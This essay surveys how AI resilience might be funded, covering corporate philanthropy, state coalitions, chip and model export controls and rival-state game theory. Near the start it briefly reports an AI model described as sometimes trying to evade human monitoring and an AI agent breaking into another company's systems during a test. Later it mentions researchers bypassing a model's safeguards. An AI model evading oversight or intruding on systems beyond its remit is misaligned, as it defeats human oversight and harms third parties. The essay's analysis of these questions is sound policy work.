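A company that pays for resilience also influences what the public hears about its products. SecureBio, for example, tests OpenAI's models for biological risks while receiving money from the OpenAI Foundation, whose board largely overlaps with the company's. The grant pays only for pathogen detection and places no limits on what SecureBio may publish. SecureBio's testing team has separate leadership and a separate budget, and it published an assessment criticising an OpenAI model's safeguards while the grant application was pending. This is encouraging, but the pressure on a grantee may grow once it has staff whose jobs depend on the grant.

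Conflicts of interest can also affect what a company chooses to fund. Paying for resilience lets a company keep building more capable models. On the day OpenAI announced its US$1 billion Daybreak commitment, it also unveiled Astra, which it called its most capable model, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). OpenAI said Astra could at times try to evade human monitoring. Two months earlier, one of the company's AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. A large gift to defenders may draw attention away from such incidents and weaken the demand for regulation.

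Some of the spending could also earn a profit. OpenAI led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, a start-up working on defences against AI-enabled biological weapons. The Star's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, as saying the aim is to make the whole system more resilient. OpenAI may well mean this, but it would also own part of a company that becomes more valuable as the threat grows.

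The companies' best reply is that the threat does not depend on any one of them. OpenAI expects attacks to spread as models around the world improve, and hospitals would still need protection if OpenAI stopped work tomorrow. This justifies accepting the companies' money, but not letting them decide how to spend it. An independent board could receive the money under the Oxford cap on any one contributor's votes.

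### Wealth tied to the price of AI shares

The OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion consists of about $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation can spend this wealth only by selling shares or borrowing against them. Shares are harder to sell in large amounts before a company lists on the stock market. Inside Philanthropy reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but had not settled on a date.

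The $25 billion pledge is about 15% of the foundation's holdings, so the foundation could meet it even if OpenAI's value fell steeply. The greater worry is that a disaster involving AI would probably push down the price of AI shares just when societies most needed money to recover. A foundation that holds one company's shares also has a financial reason to want that company to grow fast.

Other donors face the same risk. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic go public. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) points out that independent scrutiny of AI would then depend on the value of the companies under scrutiny. Only part of the $40 billion would go to AI safety or resilience, but even a tenth would exceed the $3 billion Guterres is seeking.

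American law does little to make the OpenAI Foundation spend faster, because the foundation counts as a public charity, as Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* Private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, which on $167 billion would be $8.35 billion. They also face limits on how much of a single company they may own. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, called an early $40.5 million round of OpenAI grants "embarrassingly small", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The OpenAI Foundation can fairly answer that it had almost no money until late 2025, that it has approved $1 billion since, and that hasty grants waste money.

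### Gifts at home and gifts in kind

Companies can fund work abroad, but much of their money stays in their home country. Daybreak starts in the United States, and all 163 groups in the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) are American. However, the OpenAI and Rockefeller foundations invited cities worldwide to apply for a $50 million programme on public services. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used* also describes an OpenAI grant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative for an international system to share warnings about biological threats from AI.

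OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a biological defence programme that is open to qualified applicants anywhere and gives free access to an AI model for life-sciences research. The programme also supports CEPI, an international coalition that develops vaccines against epidemics. But among governments, only the United States and its allies can get access. A company can reasonably start with the customers and laws it knows best, but a weakest-link good also needs money in places where the company has few customers and doesn't know the laws well.

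Gifts in kind can also run out. If a water company uses Daybreak credit to check all its software, it has to pay the normal price, find another donor or go back to its old methods once the credit is gone. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes that such operators lack staff and time as well as money. AI can do some of the work, but someone still has to approve each repair and make sure the pumps keep running.

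Microsoft's 2021 offer to the American government is a warning about free help from companies. The investigative outlet ProPublica reported in 2024 that Microsoft gave federal agencies free security upgrades and consultants to install them. When the free period ended, many agencies paid to keep the upgrades, because switching to a competitor would have been costly and disruptive. Former Microsoft employees told ProPublica that the company had planned this. Microsoft said its only aim was to meet an urgent government request for better security. Both accounts may be true, and the agencies probably did become safer.

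OpenAI has published the design of its own system for finding and repairing flaws so that others can adapt it. Its foundation also lets the American community groups it funds choose any company's tools, or none. Daybreak could offer utilities the same choice by giving them cash, or credit they could spend with any supplier. A small utility could then hire the technician it lacks. OpenAI would lose some future customers, and the gift would cost it the full $1 billion.

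## The case for coalitions of willing states

A few governments could start a pooled fund without waiting for the United States and China. They could agree on what to buy, split the cost and start work, then admit others later. The group might include one of the two great powers, which would bring money and AI models, but its membership might keep the other away.

A small group of states is easier to organise because each extra government brings its own demands to the negotiation, and its legislature may reject the result. In a group of five, the others also notice quickly when one stops paying. If ten states are suitable members but the plan needs only four, no single state can block it.

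### How a small group holds together

In the earlier example, ten states each gain $0.30 from every dollar that anyone spends on testing sewage for viruses. If *k* of them agree to pay a dollar each, every payer's net gain is:

0.30*k* – 1

This is positive once four states pay. In his work on environmental treaties, Scott Barrett explains how a *minimum-participation rule* can use such a threshold. The agreement binds nobody until four states have joined, so a state that signs early can't end up paying alone. The Montreal Protocol had such a rule, and took effect only after ratification by at least eleven states that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the ozone-depleting substances it controlled.

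Once four states pay, each gains $0.20. If one leaves, the other three get back only $0.90 for each dollar they pay, so they stop too, and the state that left loses its $0.20. The threat to stop is believable because the three would lose money by continuing. With a threshold of ten, it would be much less believable, since the nine remaining states would still gain $1.70 each by continuing.

The drawback is that the coalition stays small. The six states outside it each receive $1.20 of protection without paying, and a fifth member would pay a dollar for only $0.30 of extra protection. The four members spend $4 in total, but all ten states together should spend $10. Barrett concluded that treaties in general also tend to attract few lasting members when cooperation would achieve the most.

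Reserving the benefits for members changes this. If outsiders get no warnings from the sewage system, a fifth state gains $0.50 by joining. The remaining states have even more reason to join, until all ten belong and each gains $2.

The economist James Buchanan asked in 1965 how large such a club should be. More members means a smaller bill for each, but also more crowding. Take a team of engineers that restores hospitals and power grids after attacks. It costs $50 million a year, and each additional member makes the others wait longer for help, which costs each of them $2 million. With *n* members, the yearly cost to each, in millions of dollars, is:

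50/*n* + 2(*n* – 1)

Five members is the best number because each pays $18 million, compared with $18.5 million in a club of four and about $18.3 million in a club of six. A published software fix involves no crowding, so the ideal club includes every state. Excluding a state saves the members nothing and makes sense only as a way to press it to pay.

### What coalitions pay for now

Governments have already formed several coalitions to fund AI safety or cyber defence.

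| Coalition | Governments | Money | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | United Kingdom, Canada, Australia | £27 million, including company and charitable money | Research on AI models |
| Common Good Cyber Fund | Australia, Canada, Germany, Netherlands, United Kingdom | $1.9 million in pilot grants, then at least $3.5 million | Free security services and help for groups at risk |
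| Tallinn Mechanism | Thirteen, including the United States | €241.7 million by October 2025 | Civilian cyber defence for Ukraine |

The Alignment Project supports research on making AI systems do what people intend. The Paris Peace Forum calls it the first pooled international fund of its kind. The fund began in July 2025 with over £15 million, attracted more than 800 applications from 42 countries and awarded grants to 60 projects, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, so this is partly a coalition of companies.

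The project shows that governments can pool research money quickly, but Bernardi and colleagues would class the research as changing the AI. None of the £27 million pays for resilience measures such as hospital generators. The funding is also irregular. The grant announcement promised another round in the summer, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

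The Common Good Cyber Fund comes closer to paying for protection that people already use. In the fund's pilot round, the Internet Society Foundation granted $400,000 to Shadowserver. This non-profit scans the internet for vulnerable and infected machines and sends free daily reports to response teams covering 175 countries. The foundation gave another $300,000 to the group behind Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates that websites use to encrypt traffic. People in every country benefit from these services, whether or not their governments contribute.

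The Common Good Cyber Fund is small for such a broad task. Its latest call offers at least $3.5 million through about 15 two-year grants, or roughly $1.75 million a year. Its eventual target is $50 million a year, according to Help Net Security's *Common Good Cyber Fund launches to support nonprofits protecting the internet*. Canada is contributing C$5 million over more than four years, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Common Good Cyber Fund*. The fund also favours internet infrastructure, journalists and human rights groups over hospitals and water companies.

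The members of the Tallinn Mechanism work together to help defend Ukraine's civilian networks against Russian attacks. They added €60.9 million in 2025, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Tallinn Mechanism Partners Commit Over 241.7 million euros* (2025). They had a common enemy and one obvious recipient. At the 2025 rate, helping 50 countries would cost about €3 billion a year, though most poor countries are smaller than Ukraine and not at war.

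The Paris Peace Forum is trying to coordinate funders without pooling their money. In July 2026 it launched INTAiC, a network that studies how criminals and states misuse AI in cyberspace. Researchers and funders are to agree on a research roadmap, while each funder keeps control of its own grants. The Forum planned to present the first results at its meeting on 10 and 11 November, along with an AI-Cyber Threat Index that it announced in *Bridging the evidence gap on AI misuse in cyberspace*. Better evidence could stop funders from paying twice for the same study, but a hospital would still need someone to pay for repairs.

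In the same week, President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered governments and AI companies to sign a declaration on AI safety. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. They promised common methods for testing models and better sharing of warnings, but no money. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that the American Treasury secretary took part without signing and that China did not sign either. The French group CeSIA, which leads the INTAiC funding work with the Forum, said the declaration lacked teeth.

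### Owning the AI together

Coalitions could also build their own AI. In *AI Multilateralism*, Jacob Taylor and Joshua Tan propose that a few middle powers and public-interest organisations jointly own and govern computing power, data, models and applications. They outline a 36-month plan with three early pilots, one in biosecurity monitoring. Joint ownership could reassure governments that hesitate to send health data to an American or Chinese company.

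Taylor and Tan's *Public AI is the new multilateralism* cites Apertus, an open-source language model from Switzerland, as an example of what is already possible. Cloud providers and public computing centres in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore and Australia pooled capacity so that anyone could use the model. The paper's longer-term goal is an "Airbus for AI", named after the aircraft maker that European governments built up together to compete with Boeing. An international laboratory would train basic models and give them away. Participating companies and universities could then move up to 70% of their spending on that first stage of training to specialised models and practical uses.

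Taylor and Tan advise starting where the data and technology are mature and each member gains more than it gives up by cooperating. Biosecurity monitoring only partly meets these conditions. Rich members may already have laboratories and sewage samples to share, but a jointly owned model can't detect outbreaks in countries where nobody collects samples. The pilot would need to fund staff and equipment in those countries as well as computers.

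### Which measures a coalition can provide

Finding software flaws and researching vaccines suit a coalition best, because they are close to best-shot goods. Without the two great powers, the coalition would have less money, but a software fix or a vaccine would be just as useful.

Installing patches and detecting outbreaks are closer to weakest-link goods, so a coalition that protects only its members leaves the weakest countries no better protected. It can do better by also paying for outsiders' patching and detection. In the earlier example of five rich and five poor states, a minimum-participation rule of three would let three rich states start without the other two.

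The state with the weakest DNA screening may be a rich one that is unwilling to regulate, in which case funding wouldn't help. A coalition could instead require its own laboratories to buy only from suppliers that screen every order from every country. Suppliers that wanted those customers would have to comply, but the rule wouldn't affect a supplier that sold only outside the coalition.

Coalition members can save money by sharing equipment that they don't all need at once. Five states could keep a common reserve of spare transformers, since an attack on one grid may leave the others running. A common reserve of respirators would save much less, because a pandemic would reach all five at about the same time.

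### When exclusion defeats the purpose

A coalition that shares warnings only with its members gives outsiders a reason to join, but it also makes its own members less safe. If Shadowserver stopped reporting infected computers to countries that don't contribute, criminals could keep using those machines to attack the countries that do. Withholding outbreak warnings would let a disease spread among people who may later travel to member states.

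Members can more safely reserve limited resources for themselves, such as places in the queue for an emergency repair team. Even then, a fee may exclude poor states that can't afford it as well as rich states that refuse to pay. The coalition could charge according to income and admit the poorest states free, as the ozone fund does. It would lose little revenue and could still withhold benefits from rich free riders.

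### Money and models

Middle powers can afford to fund a large coalition. If Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and France alone raised $3 billion a year in proportion to their UN assessments, Japan would pay about $1,016 million, Germany $834 million, the United Kingdom $585 million and France $565 million. The total would be about 0.02% of their combined economic output. But the British share would be more than six times the annual budget of the AI Security Institute. Current contributions to the Common Good Cyber Fund also suggest that governments are far from willing to pay this much.

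The same states depend heavily on foreign AI. Taylor and Tan acknowledge that middle powers must catch up with the leading American and Chinese models, and even Apertus runs partly on Amazon's servers. Turbov (2026) warns in *Beyond the AI arms race* that a power whose AI runs another country's critical infrastructure gains leverage over that country's choices. A coalition that relied on one American company to search its software could lose access during a trade dispute.

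Open-weight models reduce this risk, but they lag behind the best closed models, which matters when attackers have the better model. The lag matters much less for other measures, because a coalition can buy generators, train technicians and install existing patches without a leading model of its own.

### Whether coalitions grow

Defenders of coalitions reply that a small coalition can grow. Turbov describes a study of 1,041 policy documents from bodies including the UN, NATO, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Despite their differences, these bodies had similar priorities, including security cooperation and the use of AI in health, although sharing a priority in a policy document does not commit anyone to fund it. Turbov concludes that states can work together without identical rules, provided their rules achieve the same result. A resilience coalition could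 apply this to contributions, with one member training technicians while another supplies equipment.

The Tallinn Mechanism is better evidence, because its members do pay. It began in 2023. Finland and Norway later joined, bringing it to 13 members by October 2025, and the World Bank became an observer. All these states benefit from Ukraine's defence, so under the simple model the newcomers would have stayed outside and let others pay. Joining may have given them something outsiders don't get, such as a say in how the group coordinates its help.

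Both newcomers are rich and border Russia, so they had unusually strong reasons to join. The United States, already a member, did not endorse the October statement. A coalition for AI resilience would have to attract states that feel less directly threatened and keep paying if its largest member lost interest.

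## The case for restricting dangerous AI first

People need defences against dangerous AI only if it reaches someone who would misuse it, so some strategists would spend first on preventing that. Few companies make the most advanced chips or train the leading models, while almost every hospital, water company and power grid needs defending. Guarding these few sources could therefore cost less than protecting the many possible targets. If the restrictions worked, they would also protect poor countries without anyone sending them money.

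### Treating chips like uranium

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, separate the danger from rival great powers from the danger from terrorists and small pariah states. They expect great powers to deter one another. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would threaten to sabotage the project, for instance by hacking its data centres. Terrorists are less predictable, so the paper proposes denying them the means, as states already do with the ingredients of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It describes three ways to do this:

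1. **Compute security.** Sellers of advanced chips would need a licence that records each buyer and any planned transfer, and inspectors would check that the chips had not moved. A chip could also work out roughly where it was from signal delays and shut itself down if smugglers had taken it abroad.
2. **Information security.** Developers would guard their models' weights against terrorists and disloyal employees, though not against a superpower's spies, which the paper considers implausible. Governments would agree to ban the open release of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.
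3. **AI security.** Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests and would check who their customers were, so that a genuine virologist could get help that an anonymous user could not.

Restricting dangerous AI first requires less of rivals than a shared fund does. The United States and China would each guard their own chips and models, because neither gains if terrorists get them. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the two countries have cooperated on nuclear, biological and chemical arms for the same selfish reason.

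Restricting dangerous AI would cost governments fairly little, mostly for licensing staff and inspectors. Chip makers would lose some sales, developers would lose some customers, and the public would lose some useful tools. But a ban on open release is a weakest-link good. If one capable developer publishes its weights, the others' restraint achieves little, and that developer may be in a country that never agreed to the ban.

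### What the United States has restricted

American chip controls are the largest existing programme of this kind. On 19 November 2026 a new rule closed a gap that had let Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres abroad. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get one. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of these chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on.

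The threshold for "significant" equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A terrorist group that rented a few dozen would be far below it, so the rule does more to slow a rival state than to stop the people Hendrycks and colleagues worry about most. The rule also formally removed an unenforced control on exports of model weights. American policy has also been unsteady. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had made it easier to sell China chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review.

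The government has also restricted finished models. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable has strong safeguards for general use. Mythos has fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend software. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to any foreigner, including its own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

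The order came after Amazon researchers reported that they had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence agencies in China or Russia would use the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). A senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

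Anthropic's account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), says that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this finding, but if it is right, the order did not delay access to the ability that had caused the alarm. The order also left defenders who used Mythos 5 to look for flaws without it for two weeks, until the government exempted some American organisations on 26 June.

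The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more programming requests that are harmless.

The legal basis for the order is uncertain. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the department had previously treated remote use of software as outside export controls. One of Anthropic's customers has sued. Anthropic itself, in its statement on the day of the order, supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases if a law set out a transparent and fair process.

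### Why the buffer runs out

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts that terrorists may use AI for catastrophic attacks but rejects the comparison with uranium, because the computing power needed for any given AI ability has kept shrinking, unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. Within a couple of years, a task that once took a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming laptop.

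Toner therefore distinguishes two goals. Chip controls can plausibly limit who builds the most advanced model, which may take hundreds of thousands of chips. Keeping people from getting AI with a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, would mean watching more people every year with less and less success.

On this view, restriction provides only an adaptation buffer, which governments should use to build resilience. Toner would still lengthen the buffer where the drawbacks are small, for example by keeping leading models closed for months or years and testing them early for dangerous abilities. She concedes that if AI advances very fast, even a well-used buffer may be too short to prevent a catastrophe.

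### How long a buffer lasts

Suppose the first developer to reach a dangerous ability spends $100 million on computing, and a small group can afford $1 million. If the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, the group can afford it after this many years:

t = ln(100) / ln(*r*)

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. If training costs fall at that rate, a group with $1 million could afford to match a model that cost $100 million to train after 2.6 years. A group with $100,000 would have to wait 3.9 years.

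Other estimates of the yearly fall vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a factor of 16 to 60 for recent models and cites an older estimate of three. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the high figures depend on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers used unusually large amounts of computing for their results.

| Yearly fall in cost | Wait with $1 million | Wait with $100,000 |
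|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 16 times | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

Cheaper chips would shorten all these waits. More importantly, the group does not have to train a model if another developer publishes one with the same ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills in October 2026. At the sixfold rate, a ban on open release that every developer obeyed could therefore add two to three years to the buffer. That is a large gain, but Chinese companies make the leading open models, so they would have to cooperate.

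The screening of DNA orders shows how long a resilience measure can take. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Toner took this as a sign that the buffer for that ability had already begun. The new American rule on screening takes full effect in October 2027, 32 months after OpenAI's report and 11 months after the White House announced the rule.

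OpenAI's report was about Deep Research, a tool that ran on a version of the company's o3 model. In January 2026 Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.5, which scores slightly higher than o3 on Epoch AI's index of general ability. The index does not measure how much a model helps with pathogens. But if Kimi helps as much with them as o3 did, the buffer lasted 11 months, and the defence will not be ready until 21 months after it ended.

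Supporters of restriction can use this example to argue that governments act too slowly for anyone to rely on resilience. Toner could answer that if the White House had issued the same 11-month rule when the warning came, it would have taken effect just as Kimi K2.5 appeared.

### One chokepoint or many defences

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan object to restriction for another reason. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that it relies on a single chokepoint. If someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, the restriction fails everywhere at once, and the damage is worst in a society that has built no other defences. Resilience consists of many separate defences, so the failure of one matters less.

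Kapoor and Narayanan expect restrictions to become harsher as they become less effective. Once chip controls stop working, a government that still wants to keep an AI capability from spreading has to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. The less it has invested in resilience, the more pressure it will face to take these steps. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restriction to say in advance where they would stop.

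The June order fits their description of an extraordinary measure well. It was a precaution, it applied to a company and its customers rather than to criminals, and it bypassed the usual process. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). By October, the informal arrangements that followed amounted to a licensing system whose rules the government had not published, as Conner argues in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

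Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why a government may restrict AI even when resilience would work better. An executive can issue an order alone, and companies bear most of the cost. Resilience needs legislation, public money and cooperation among many agencies, which the United States has found difficult. The national programmes described earlier support this point, as they mostly rely on existing budgets. Restriction is politically easier partly because its costs do not appear in any government budget.

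Kapoor and Narayanan's historical evidence is weaker. They note that automated tools have long found software flaws at a scale no human can match, and that defenders benefited because the tools were freely available. But the main beneficiaries were organisations with engineers to run the tools and fix the flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and small public agencies remain poorly defended, and that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run.

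### How long restriction can hold

The disagreement over whether to restrict dangerous AI or build defences first is mostly about time. Until a defence is ready, using restriction to delay the threat by another month does as much good as finishing the defence a month sooner, so a government should fund whichever costs less. Once the defence is in place, restriction matters much less. Whether to restrict first depends on how long restriction can hold, which differs between threats.

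For cyberattacks, the buffer between closed and open models is short. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, close to Epoch's figure. Half a year may be long enough for a large software company to search its own code for vulnerabilities with a closed model. It is probably too short for a rural hospital to hire a technician, and poorer countries will need longer still. Once attackers have a capable open model, slow patching becomes very dangerous. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

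Restriction is more useful against biological attacks, because an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as a model. Those other requirements do not become six times cheaper every year, and governments can screen and restrict DNA orders long after the relevant AI has spread. Hendrycks and colleagues see value in such screening, as do Kapoor and Narayanan, though Bernardi and colleagues would count it as resilience rather than restriction. Delay is also more valuable when one attack could start a pandemic. Even a few extra months before the release of an open model with expert virology skills could help greatly if governments used them to finish setting up screening and stockpile respirators.

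If an attack requires the very best AI, and so more computing power than any small group can get, chip controls can prevent it for longer. But by Toner's argument this protection is also temporary, since the same attack will need fewer chips each year.

Better measurements of the lag between closed and open models would settle much of this. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, but only four to six months on public ones. Published comparisons also leave out models that companies keep to themselves, so the lag may be longer for an ability that a developer discovers and reports before release. The most useful figures would come from private tests of specific dangerous skills, repeated every few months on both kinds of model.

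The November chip rule could test the case for restriction. If Chinese developers lose access to rented chips and the lag in cyber skills grows from half a year to two years, restriction will have given governments enough time to build many defences, including a screening rule like the American one. If the lag stays near half a year, chip controls will have done little to delay attackers, and governments will have to start building defences before the dangerous ability appears.

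## Whether rival states will pay for protection they share

Extra time is useful only if somebody pays for defences while it lasts. The United States and China are the states best able to pay, but they are rivals. A state that doesn't want its rival to gain may refuse to pay for shared protection, even when paying would leave it better off.

### How much a state minds its rival's gain

Political scientists argued about this around 1990. Liberal institutionalists held that international institutions can help states cooperate even though no world government enforces their promises. Joseph Grieco replied in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that they had misunderstood their opponents, the realists. Realists hold that a state with nobody to protect it fears both that a partner will cheat and that an honest partner will gain more from the deal and later use the advantage against it.

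A simple formula, related to one of Grieco's, adds this fear to the theory:

value to a state = its own net gain – *k* × its rival's net gain

If *k* is 0, the state ignores its rival. If *k* is 1, it cares only about the gap between them.

Suppose a state gains $1.20 from each dollar it spends on shared protection, while its rival gains $0.80 without paying. The payer values the purchase at:

(1.20 – 1) – 0.80*k*

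For each dollar it spends, the payer nets 20 cents and its rival gains 80. If the payer counts each dollar of its rival's gain as a loss of *k* dollars, spending leaves it worse off once *k* exceeds 0.25, so even mild rivalry is enough to stop the spending. Olson would expect a large state to pay for everyone's protection, but it may pay nothing if its main rival also benefits.

If the states share the bill, with the rival paying $0.30 of each dollar and the first state paying $0.70, each comes out $0.50 ahead, and both should accept at any *k* below 1. Rivalry can help bring about such a split. When *k* is below 0.25, the rival knows the first state will pay anyway, so it contributes nothing. Above 0.25, the first state can credibly refuse to pay alone, so the rival has to contribute or go without protection.

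Weakest-link goods work differently, because both states have to spend before either is safer. Suppose each unit of protection costs each of two rivals $1 and is worth $3 to each. If both buy a unit, each gains $2 and values the result at 2 – 2*k*, which is positive at any *k* below 1 because both gain the same amount.

The difficulty arises when one state has already spent its dollar. The other can match it, or hold back and leave its rival a dollar poorer and no safer. Holding back brings the second state nothing directly, but it values the rival's lost dollar at *k*. Matching is worth 2 – 2*k* to it, so it prefers to hold back when *k* exceeds two-thirds. The table shows how one state values each outcome.

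| Who buys the unit | Own net gain | Rival's net gain | Value if *k* = 0.5 | Value if *k* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $2 | $2 | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| Only the rival | $0 | –$1 | $0.50 | $0.80 |
| Only this state | –$1 | $0 | –$1.00 | –$1.00 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

At a *k* of 0.8, both states would rather raise their protection together than not at all, but each would prefer to hold back while the other wasted its money. Buying in small instalments can solve this problem. A state that holds back on one unit gains $0.40 by its own reckoning, but if its rival then stops buying, the state loses $0.40 on every later unit. When several units remain, it does better to keep matching its rival's purchases, as long as neither side knows which unit will be the last.

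Grieco's critics disputed the size of *k*, the weight a state gives to gaps between a rival's gains and its own. Robert Powell, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), traced concern about these gaps to the constraints states face, not to their preferences. In his model, a state worries about a rival's gain when the rival could benefit from using it in an attack, and worries much less when attacking would badly hurt the attacker. Nuclear weapons would make war between the United States and China very damaging to both, but hacking carries little risk for the attacker. By Powell's reasoning, *k* should be low for respirators and high for anything that helps a hacker.

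Duncan Snidal argued that relative gains matter most between two states and matter less as more take part. Suppose two of ten equal rivals make a deal worth $2 to each, and each state weighs its own gain against the average gain of the other nine. That average is only $0.22, so even a state that cared a lot about its rivals' gains would sign. The argument is less reassuring for AI resilience because shared protection benefits all nine whether they sign or not, so the average stays high. Two states are also far ahead of the rest in AI, which makes the rivalry more like the two-state case.

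Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated each other in 1993 in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. He found Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other reasons for states to care about relative gains. The debate was mostly about models and included no estimate of *k*, a state's sensitivity to relative gains, for the United States and China.

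### Smallpox and the Cold War

The eradication of smallpox is the best historical evidence that rivals can pay for shared protection. Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed a worldwide campaign in 1958. The Soviet Union had eliminated the disease at home in the 1930s, but travellers could bring it back. In late December 1959, a man returning from India brought it to Moscow, where more than 40 people caught it.

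Over the next two decades the Soviet Union donated about 1.4 billion doses of vaccine. Even at one cent each, the doses would have been worth $14 million.

The United States was slower than the Soviet Union to commit to eradicating smallpox. President Lyndon Johnson backed the effort in 1965, and his government then funded a campaign in 20 countries of West and Central Africa. An American, D. A. Henderson, ran the World Health Organization's programme, which used Soviet vaccine for much of its work. Both governments probably also wanted credit among newly independent countries, and if so, their rivalry gave them a reason to pay.

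The formula may explain why rivalry did not stop them. Eradication saved Americans about $1.5 billion over ten years, while international aid for the whole campaign came to $98 million. If the Soviet Union saved as much as the United States, the United States could have paid the whole $98 million and still come out ahead at any *k* below about 0.93. That is a high estimate of Soviet savings, so the true limit was probably higher.

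Smallpox vaccine was also safe to share. It contains a different, milder virus, so a country that received it learned nothing about making smallpox into a weapon. Inspectors could also measure progress by counting the remaining cases, whereas AI resilience has no such measure.

Even so, the Soviet Union exploited the eradication of smallpox. Ken Alibek, a senior Soviet weapons scientist who defected in 1992, later said his country had produced the virus by the tonne. Eradication made that weapon more dangerous because other countries had stopped vaccinating. If American officials had foreseen this in the 1960s, they might have given *k* a much higher value.

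### Paying to secure a former enemy's weapons

In 1991 the United States agreed to pay to make a former enemy's arsenal safer. As the Soviet Union broke up, its long-range nuclear weapons were spread over Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and their guards were going unpaid. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to allow up to $400 million from the defence budget for transporting, storing and dismantling the weapons. Congress funded the programme for two decades, spending several billion dollars in total. The programme helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons on their soil.

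The United States funded Nunn-Lugar because it feared that a bomb or its ingredients would reach terrorists or a hostile government. China and the United States have a similar fear about AI. But Nunn-Lugar is weaker evidence than the smallpox campaign that rivals will pay for shared protection. The Soviet Union was collapsing, so *k* was unusually low, and many of the payments improved the relative position of the United States by destroying missiles that had been aimed at it. American money that secured a Chinese power grid would worsen that position.

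Congress still worried about relative gains. Critics argued that each dollar of American aid freed a Russian dollar for new weapons, and the law made aid conditional on Russia's restraint in modernising its forces. American contractors did much of the work, which probably made the aid easier for Congress to accept. A resilience programme could also use contractors from the donor country, if the recipient trusted them.

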